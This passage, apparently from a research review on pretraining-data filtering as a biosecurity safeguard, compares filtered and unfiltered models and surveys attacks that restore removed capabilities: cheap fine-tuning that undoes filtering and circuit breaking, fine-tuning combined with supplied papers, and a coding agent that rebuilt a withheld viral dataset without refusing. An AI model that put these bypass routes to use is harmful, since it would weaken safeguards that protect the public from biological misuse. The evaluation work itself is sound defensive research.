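Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answers it must withhold. They varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training material from 30% to 100%. For each model, they measured how much hazardous knowledge it showed with the marker and how selectively it refused without it, meaning how much more often it refused hazardous questions than harmless ones. Selectivity rose with knowledge, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs, but training on wrong answers may also have affected the models in other ways.

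Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite. They trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer general ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused general questions almost as often as health questions, although it did better when the refusal was a single special token instead of a sentence.

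The two tests draw the line between refusing and answering in very different places. Rathi and Radford's test separates health questions from general requests unrelated to medicine, which are easy to tell apart. They suggest that their model simply learned to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't. This would explain why token removal helped and loss masking didn't, since only token removal hides the medical words completely. Lee and colleagues asked their models to refuse hazardous virology questions and answer ordinary ones. These overlap heavily, and both kinds would be equally unfamiliar to a model that had never learned any virology.

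A result from Rathi and Radford supports this explanation. Their models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtering a whole subject may therefore make it easier to refuse everything in that subject, but harder to refuse only the dangerous part.

Lee and colleagues didn't test a model pretrained on filtered data, so their results can't show that filtering makes refusals less precise. Their refusal-only model started from the same chat model as the others, so it had learned the hazardous material before it was trained to refuse. Its poor selectivity suggests that knowing the material isn't enough for precise refusals, and that practising the hazardous answers also matters. A direct test would pretrain two models, one on data with hazardous virology filtered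 out and one on unfiltered data, then train both to refuse hazardous virology questions and count how many ordinary virology questions each still answers.

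## Measuring what a filtered model no longer knows

A filtered model may fail questions about pathogens because the filter removed the relevant training data, or because the model is too weak to have answered them anyway. The fair test is to train two models the same way, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus, and compare their scores. Few developers have published such a comparison, and most published comparisons involve small models.

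### Why the two models have to match

OpenAI's test of its own filter was hard to interpret because it lacked a matched pair. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the company reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o on its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests but had trained without the same cut in biology text. The researchers trained o4-mini to stop refusing and expected it to beat gpt-oss on biology, but gpt-oss's biology scores were "not off trend". The filter may have done little, but the two models could also differ in size, data or later training, and any of these could have hidden an effect. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien finds this result hard to reconcile with the positive results from his own team and Anthropic. Those two teams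 used matched pairs, which may partly explain the difference.

Evo 2, a DNA model, has a similar problem. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later improved some of its abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

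The paired models need the same design, settings and number of training tokens. Equal token counts keep the comparison fair but hide the effect of losing data. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, stresses that filtering leaves a developer with less data when large models need more. A developer running short of text should therefore also compare the models without replacing the text that filtering removed.

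Topping up the filtered data also changes the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some text twice. If the removed documents were of average length, removing 8.42% of the pretraining documents meant repeating about 9% of the rest. A model usually learns less from repeated text than from new text, so this could slightly lower the filtered model's general scores. Chen and colleagues avoided repetition by drawing on a larger pool, but this gave their filtered model documents that the unfiltered model wasn't trained on, which could raise its scores.

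Small changes on unrelated tests may therefore come from the substitute text. In two of the larger protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, filtering out viral proteins improved one kind of prediction about non-viral proteins by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, probably because the freed training time went to non-viral proteins. A developer could separate the two effects by training a third model, for which they remove a random set of documents as large as the filtered set and top up the corpus in the same way.

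### Scores of the biology-filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues tested their 6.9-billion-parameter models on WMDP's biology questions and on several general tests. MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. The strong filter used keywords throughout training, and the weak filter added a classifier during annealing.

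| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

Filtering lowered the WMDP score by 12 to 13 points, far more than sampling error on 1,273 questions could explain. The general scores hardly changed, except that the weak filter's LAMBADA score rose by seven points. Removing biology shouldn't make a model better at guessing the last word of a story, so this gain probably comes from the replacement documents or from chance differences between training runs. The gain also lifts the weak filter's average on the four general tests above the unfiltered model's. Without LAMBADA, the three models' averages are 59.0%, 58.3% and 59.2%, which still supports the claim that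 filtering did little harm to general performance.

The harder test is whether the model still knows the biology that the filter should have left alone. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, excluding its virology and medical genetics questions, which overlap with WMDP. They show the biology scores in a chart and describe the effects on general performance as minor, but their main table of scores gives only MMLU as a whole. An auditor should ask for the biology score separately, because biology is a small part of MMLU and a sizeable loss there would barely change the overall score.

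### A one-third cut in a small margin

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic report their result as a relative score, which removes the effect of blind guessing. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%. Their unfiltered model scored 33.7% on WMDP questions and their filtered one 30.8%, so the share of the above-chance score that remained was

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

This is the "33%" reduction in the summary, a drop of 2.9 points in absolute terms. If each answer is either learned or a blind guess, the unfiltered model had learned about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered model about 8.

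The small margin also makes the percentage imprecise. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of plus or minus 0.4 points on each score. If that is one standard error, the true reduction could be from about 22% to 44%. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code or harmless chemistry and biology, while the mathematics results were noisier.

Comparing against a baseline this weak can show that the filter removed something the test measures, but not how the same filter would affect a model that answers most of the questions correctly. It also provides little evidence about danger, because even the unfiltered model had too little knowledge to be much help to an attacker.

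Filtering could well have a larger effect on stronger models. Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered protein models of five sizes on predicting how mutations change a viral protein. Filtering caused a statistically significant drop in performance only in the two largest, with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones improved quickly on viral proteins and the filtered ones gained only 36% as much, so the smallest models had little of this ability for filtering to remove. Roland and colleagues also found that the gap widened with size in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. However, a much larger model might work out missing facts from the science that remains, and none of these studies tested models large enough to rule that out.

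### How multiple-choice tests mislead

A model can answer many of WMDP's biology questions correctly without knowing the biology, because the correct answer is often the longest. Similarly, someone who has never baked could probably guess that a loaf failed to rise because "the water was hot enough to kill the yeast" if the other options were "cold flour", "old salt" and "a wet bowl". O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, which is higher than either of their filtered models.

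They repaired the test in two ways. First, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. The models chose the correct answer 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from blind guessing. Removing those 405 questions left 868.

For the second repair, they hid the options. The model reads only the question, and a program calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation:

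score of an answer = average log-probability of its tokens

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Averaging keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they contain fewer tokens. The model can't compare the options, so it can't pick the odd one out. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out 197 that make no sense without the options (one has the option "Both A and C").

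| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 guessable questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| 868 remaining questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| 1,076 questions with options hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |

Every score is lower on the 868 questions than on the full test, but filtering removes about half of the above-chance score on both. The filtered models still score about nine points above chance, which is too large a gap to be luck. They may have kept some real knowledge, or they may be using shortcuts that the three other models did not find.

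With the options hidden, both filtered models score at chance, within sampling error. O'Brien and colleagues trained two more models with other combinations of the same filters, and these scored 25% and 26%. These results are the best evidence that filtering removed the knowledge, but hiding the options makes the test much harder. Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger open-weight model from Meta, scores 72% on the full test and 46% with the options hidden. A model may be able to pick the correct answer from a list even if it wouldn't have produced that wording itself, so a chance score with the options hidden doesn't prove that filtering removed all of the knowledge.

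The 405 guessable questions also test some knowledge. If a model could answer them from their format alone, filtering should have left the scores unchanged, but they fell by 17 to 24 points. Some of these questions probably have only one option that is a true statement, which a model with the relevant knowledge can spot without seeing the question. Discarding them may therefore discard some real evidence, so they are worth reporting separately.

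O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered model scored lower because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. They trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after running the keyword filter over them. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

A more serious concern is that the filter and the test share a source. The keywords and many of the classifier's examples came from WMDP's collection of dual-use papers, which includes papers used to write the questions. The filter may therefore be better at removing the answers to these questions than at removing dangerous biology in general. WMDP's developers haven't said which question came from which paper, so nobody can easily test the filter on questions from papers that weren't used to build it.

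A perfect filter also might not lower the score to 25%. In a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found 20 that test harmless knowledge, such as how to change a file's permissions. A model that kept its 58% accuracy on those and guessed the rest would score about 30%. *SHRED* (2026) reports that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge that isn't in the supplied collection of papers. A score of exactly 25% could therefore mean that the filter removed too much.

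### What the tests leave out

WMDP's biology questions test whether a model knows facts. Someone trying to grow a virus would also need practical skill, such as noticing that a cell culture looks wrong and working out why. SecureBio has harder tests, including one on virology troubleshooting and the test of practical knowledge about human pathogens on which Reflection AI's Beam scored 61%. OpenAI used both in its gpt-oss study. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained are probably too weak for these tests to show the effect of filtering, because the filtered and unfiltered models would both score near chance.

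Those models also can't read images, and the researchers skipped formal instruction fine-tuning because they planned to test only single questions. The results can't show whether a filtered model could plan an experiment over many steps, look things up, run biological software and correct its own mistakes. The best test of practical help would be a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, some with the filtered model and some with the unfiltered one.

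The models O'Brien and colleagues trained are also much smaller and less capable than current ones. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and Beam has about 70 times as many parameters. A matched pair at full size would solve this, but few developers would pay for a second pretraining run. Pairs at several smaller sizes are affordable and would at least show the trend with size. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained all their models under a computing contract worth $476,000.

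### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should ask a developer for the following:

- The scores of both models in each pair, at three or more sizes, with their token counts and an account of how the developer replaced the lost text. Repeat runs at the smallest size would show how much scores vary by chance.
- Raw accuracy, the score from guessing and the number of questions, as well as any relative reduction. *ICCU* (2026) lists only 408 chemistry questions in WMDP, so a chemistry score has a margin of error of more than four points.
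- Results with the options hidden and on questions that models can't guess from the options alone, along with the score from always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues have published their repaired question sets and paired models, so the auditor can check the method on those first.
- Results on new questions by experts who haven't seen the filter or the material used to build it.
- A separate score for each dangerous topic. In the largest protein models, filtering greatly reduced the ability to predict mutations in the family that includes HIV but barely affected the family that includes influenza. The average for all viruses hid this difference.
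- The loss on held-out text about the removed subject, which *DETER* uses alongside ordinary tests. Loss can reveal changes too small for a quiz to detect, although it also reflects vocabulary and style.
- Scores on neighbouring subjects, with a limit set in advance for how large a loss is acceptable. "No significant drop" may only mean that the test was too small. Maiwald and colleagues instead showed that any change in how well their models predicted non-viral proteins was smaller than a stated limit.
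- For the released model, results on laboratory troubleshooting and on tasks that require tools, measured on a version that the developer has trained not to refuse. Otherwise, a refusal could pass for ignorance.

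## How removed capabilities come back

A filtered model can regain what it lost in two ways. Someone with the weights can train it further on the removed subject, and anyone who can prompt the model can paste the missing information into the prompt. Filtering slows the first method but does very little to prevent the second.

### Further training

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by training them on the dual-use papers collected for WMDP. Each attack went through the papers twice, which took up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They attacked each model four times, twice by training all the weights and twice by training only a LoRA adapter.

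For comparison, they attacked an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which earlier tests had found was the hardest safeguard to undo. Circuit breaking trains small add-ons at several layers of a finished model. The training aims to leave the model's internal activity unchanged when it reads harmless text, but to turn that activity at right angles to its original direction when it reads text on the forbidden subject. This turn scrambles the information that later layers would have used. In a stronger version, a second program also disturbs the model's internal activity during training to try to bring the unwanted answers back.

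The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as these safeguards. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident.

The filtered models did worse against one attack, which disturbs a model's internal activity without changing its weights. The attack raised their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when the answer options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

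The experiment ended at 10,000 steps, so that figure isn't a measured point at which the safeguard fails, but Maiwald and colleagues cite it as the training needed to recover the lost performance. Using the hardware time O'Brien and colleagues reported, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run takes close to 10 hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. If the filtered models were still behind at the end of the run, full recovery would cost more, but probably not enough to matter. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands.

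### Is suitable data the real obstacle?

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the attacker's main difficulty may be finding good text to train on. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute.

The $200,000 probably overstates the cost of the papers, because it also paid for writing the test questions. Only the first collector has to pay this cost. WMDP's developers share their collection with researchers who register, and a leaked collection of more dangerous text would cost the next attacker nothing. An attacker could also run a published filter on a public corpus to collect such text.

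An attacker may need knowledge that nobody has written down clearly, or that only an expert could distinguish from mistakes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which describes OpenAI's attack on its own gpt-oss model, gives some support to this view. The researchers assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They used OpenAI's best internal training methods and several specially built biology datasets, and noted that assembling some of these probably took more expertise than a novice has. The model improved on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. This could have been due to the data or the model itself.

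I think the data-scarcity reply holds reasonably well for a novice working alone, and for knowledge missing from the public literature. It is much weaker against a group that includes a biologist. O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting dangerous text relates to the text's effect in training.

### Viral proteins

Protein models are a harder test of the data-scarcity reply. A protein language model reads a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. In a study published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a widely used model of this kind. They trained models of five sizes on 315 billion tokens each and compared four filters, each of which removes everything the narrower ones remove.

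| Filter | Sequences removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

They trained the largest model only on the full corpus and with the two widest filters. The next table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins. The loss column shows how much worse the filtered model became at filling in hidden letters. The mutation column shows the change in the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations. A correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no relationship. The last column shows the cost of undoing the widest filter. The paper gives this cost for the largest model, and the costs for the other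 models are calculated by applying the same rate to the paper's compute figures.

| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Change in mutation correlation | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | About $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | About $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | $47–79 |

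Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any model size, so the filters were very selective. Widening the filters gave diminishing returns. In the 650-million-parameter model, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

Much of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. In the largest model, they accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss among the virus families with enough test sequences to measure. The unfiltered model had learned little about many other families but predicted retroviruses far better than any other, so filtering could remove more ability there.

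To reverse the filtering, Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. At every size, the filtered model matched its unfiltered counterpart on average within 5,000 steps, though its scores on a few individual mutation tests remained lower. Retraining the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47–79. At the same hourly rate, pretraining that model would cost about $19,000, so recovery took less than half a percent of the original computation.

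That range is also for the most expensive case, unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, recovery cost about $4–6 for proteins from pathogens on official control lists and $2 or less for influenza A. The attack slightly worsened the models' predictions for non-viral proteins but improved those for viral proteins by much more. In a later test, the researchers trained the largest recovered model and its unfiltered counterpart on the same mutation measurements, and the two performed almost equally well on viral proteins.

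The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when they stopped, so longer pretraining would probably make filtering look more effective. It might also make the removed capabilities harder to recover.

The cost estimates leave out finding the data, which is fair for proteins because public databases record the organism that each sequence comes from. The researchers used those records to decide what to remove, and anyone can use them to find the removed sequences without a biologist judging each one. With text, a person or program has to decide whether a paper teaches anything dangerous. Protein sequences also come in the format the model trains on, so an attacker has little cleaning to do.

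The filtered model even regained some ability without any viral data. Maiwald and colleagues trained it on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, and its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. The Wikipedia text that O'Brien and colleagues used had no such effect, probably because it has little to do with biology, whereas the protein model was trained on the same task it was later tested on. Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore restore some of a removed capability, and developers should test the kinds of fine-tuning that users are likely to do.

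### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Two prominent biological models rely on this kind of filtering. Evo 2, the DNA model, was trained without viruses that infect complex organisms. ESM3-open is a protein model whose developers removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. Filtering made ESM3-open much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but the three attacks described below were all on Evo 2.

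Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They measured perplexity, which is about 4 when a model guesses blindly among the four letters of DNA. The original model scored 3.84 on these genomes, barely better than guessing. Training lowered the score to 2.16, but some of that drop could be memorisation. On 12 genomes held out of training, the score fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, which was not a statistically significant improvement over a control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria.

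They also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, although it had never trained on that virus. The trained model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the original model did no better than chance. EVEscape, a specialised public program, scored 0.8. An attacker would do better with EVEscape on this task, though a general model might help with tasks that no specialised tool covers.

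A removed capability is much easier to restore when the training viruses are closely related to the target. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, trained Evo 2 on all but one species of a genus, a group of closely related species. After 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours of H100 time, it predicted the missing species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on from the start. When they held back a whole genus, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by about 20% in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. A filter that removes one species but leaves its close relatives available is therefore easy to undo, while a whole genus missing from public data would be a more serious obstacle.

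Wei and colleagues also raised the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164, using 28.9 hours of H100 time. That correlation is still weak, but it is close to the score of the public ESM-2 model, whose developers hadn't filtered out viruses. Wei's team then got 0.159 from the original Evo 2 without changing its weights, by using 5,600 labelled examples to fit a simple formula that predicts mutation effects from the model's internal activity.

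Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that Evo 2 had learned something relevant despite the filter, which is plausible because viral proteins follow many of the same rules as other proteins. But they also ran the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, and their figures imply a correlation of about 0.10. About two-thirds of Evo 2's score may therefore come from the labelled examples rather than from anything it had learned about viruses.

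Coding agents reduce the skill these attacks require. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that an AI engineer with no background in biology used Anthropic's Claude Code to partly repeat the first Evo 2 attack in a weekend in March 2026, at a cost of about $760. Black and colleagues had withheld their dataset, but the agent built a similar one from public sources and never refused. Perplexity on held-back viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but the drop was again not statistically significant. Training code that other researchers had published since the original attack also made the work faster. Righetti and colleagues consider the misuse risk from Evo 2 low even after such training, because better public models exist.

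They also argue that some biological data is a bottleneck. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train, while the decades of laboratory work behind its training data cost about $12 billion. The data-scarcity reply is strongest for measurements like these, as long as they stay out of public databases. This supports the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues to control access to new pathogen data. Such controls would protect a filtered model more than filtering out data that anyone can download.

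### Model size and the cost of recovery

The evidence conflicts on whether filtered models become harder to retrain as they grow. In the medical experiments, Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up with an unfiltered model. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grew with model size when protein models had to fill in hidden letters.

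The teams' different pretraining budgets could produce this conflict. Rathi and Radford's budget grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, while Maiwald and colleagues' did not. Suppose, for example, that a small model needs 10 million tokens to recover and a model 30 times larger needs 100 million.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed to recover | 10 million | 100 million |
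| Share, if they pretrained on 1.2 billion and 36 billion tokens | 0.83% | 0.28% |
| Share, if both pretrained on 315 billion tokens | 0.003% | 0.03% |

The larger model needs ten times as much text, but that text's share of the pretraining budget falls if the budget grows with the model and rises if the budget is fixed. Both results could therefore be right, though the subjects and types of model also differ.

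The protein result is also less certain for the largest models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that recovery took 4.1–4.6 units of compute for the 650-million-parameter model and 14–24 units for the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, so dividing its range by 4.1 to compare amounts of text gives 3.4–5.9, which includes the smaller model's whole range. The larger model may have needed more text than the smaller one, or slightly less. The increase with model size is clearer between the smaller models, and for predicting mutations.

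The total compute needed to restore a capability matters more to an attacker than the share. In the protein study, this total rose with model size, because larger models use more compute per token and filtering leaves them with a bigger gap to close. Larger models learned faster per step, but not by enough to offset this.

Model size alone is unlikely to make recovery unaffordable. If an attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model costs $50, training a model 100 times larger on the same amount of text would cost about $5,000. Cost would become a serious obstacle only if the larger model also needed far more text, and neither study tested models anywhere near that size.

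### Supplying the missing information

An attacker doesn't need to retrain the model if they give it the relevant text. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper from the WMDP collection. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered once without the abstract ("closed-book") and once with it ("open-book").

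Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book test. Filtering had removed facts about biology, but the filtered models could still find an answer in a passage and match it to an option. Any model useful for reading documents needs that ability, so a better filter wouldn't solve the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the search tool needed for this without a model, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about their test, where one abstract contains the whole answer. A model might help more with comparing dozens of papers, translating them or explaining their jargon, which the test didn't cover, though a model that never learned the basics of the subject might struggle with such work even when given the papers.

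Circuit breaking helped here. Models with it did badly even when the abstract contained the answer, because it disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, wherever that text comes from. Combining it with filtering also made models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to attempts to directly disturb their internal activity. The methods complement each other because filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights, while circuit breaking hinders the use of knowledge in the prompt.

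None of the defences held when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. The fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the abstract makes up for the missing knowledge. For an open-weight model, combining the defences therefore adds steps for the attacker but can't rule out success. It is more promising for a model behind a company's interface, as long as the company controls any fine-tuning it offers.

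A filtered model can still use information in documents it is given. This also helps a provider that controls access, because the provider can keep dual-use documents in a separate database for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The model could then use those documents to answer a vaccine researcher's questions, without having learned them in training or making them available to other users. The provider could add or withdraw documents without retraining the model, limit each user to the topics they need, and record what they look up. Someone who stole the weights still wouldn't have the database.

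This arrangement protects only the documents in the database. An untrusted user who already has a dangerous paper can paste it into the prompt, so the provider still needs circuit breaking or a program that checks what users submit. If the model can search the web, the provider also has to control what it finds there. The tests used short passages, so a provider should check that a filtered model can use a whole database well enough for the researchers it is meant to serve.

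### Search tools and text written by other models

Giving a model a search tool automates the open-book attack, because the model can look for the missing passage itself. OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss tests this most closely. The researchers trained the model to browse the web while answering biology questions, because they had found earlier that browsing substantially improved results on such tests. On average, its scores on four outside tests were similar to those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and about three to five points above those of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, with browsing.

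We can't tell from that comparison how much of the filter's effect browsing cancelled out. gpt-oss had no unfiltered twin, and besides filtering out hazardous material, its developers had only halved the amount of text in several biology datasets. A direct test would run a filtered model and its unfiltered twin on the same long tasks, with and without search. If the filtered model does worse without search but equally well with it, filtering offers little protection once the model is part of an agent. Maiwald and colleagues raise the same concern about protein models that look up related sequences while they work.

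Removed knowledge could also return through synthetic training text. O'Brien and colleagues may have seen this when they tried to strengthen their filter with false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dual-use papers with errors, once subtly enough that a non-expert wouldn't notice and once with drastic changes, and added the results to the annealing data. The false papers seemed to make the models slightly slower to relearn the subject under attack, but often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions.

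O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the style of biology to exploit weaknesses in the test. Alternatively, the rewritten papers may have kept some true details from the originals, such as which techniques belong with which organisms. Testing the models on details that the rewriting definitely changed would help distinguish between the two explanations.

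Developers should take the second possibility seriously, because models now write much of the text used late in training. More than half of the Olmo 3 annealing data was synthetic. A model trained on unfiltered data can put back facts that the developer removed from the web pages, perhaps in a clearer form. The developer should run the same filter on synthetic text and fine-tuning answers, and an auditor should ask which models wrote them.

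## What filtering costs and what it does not change

Filtering has worked best at limiting what a model knows how to do. Its results are much more mixed for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. A model may lack the precise information needed to grow a virus, but it needs hardly any information to insult a user or go along with a harmful request.

### Filtering toxic and harmful text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. Two later studies looked at what happens when developers train such models further.

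In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They taught each trained model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Before this fine-tuning, all the models refused almost all harmful requests. Afterwards, their refusal rates differed greatly, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

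| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of documents that scored 1–3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on documents that scored 4–5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on harmful documents | 20.0% |

The rewriting keeps the facts and adds context. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

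The five-point rise from filtering alone could partly be chance, since results vary between training runs. The gain from rewriting and refusals is much larger, but those models were also trained on many examples of good behaviour, so exposure to harmful subjects may not account for the whole gain.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It compared models that were given the rewritten text and refusals from the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. With ordinary sampling, the models that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe before instruction tuning, and those that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. None of the four schedules was ordinary unfiltered training, so the study shows that safe text alone is worse than safe text plus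 lessons about harm, but not that it is worse than no filtering.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, the cleaned web corpus, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The forum's share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, and steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts.

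| Treatment | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The fairest comparison is probably between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic and its ability to predict ordinary text was less damaged. Once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data, adding more made the steered models more toxic again.

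Li and colleagues explain this by the way models store concepts. A model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. The entanglement of concept *i* is its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If the nearest concept to toxicity lies 30 degrees away, the entanglement is about 0.87, so pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.87 units along the other concept. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more data about it.

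The evidence for this in the real language models is weaker. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity recognised toxic text only about one percentage point better, on average, when the models had been trained with 25% forum text. With strong steering, jailbreaks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a gap that sampling error could explain.

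### Why knowledge may be different

O'Brien and colleagues had to reconcile these results with the success of their biology filter. They suggest that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it, but that this applies only to propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, and a model that isn't trained on those documents has little information from which to derive the facts.

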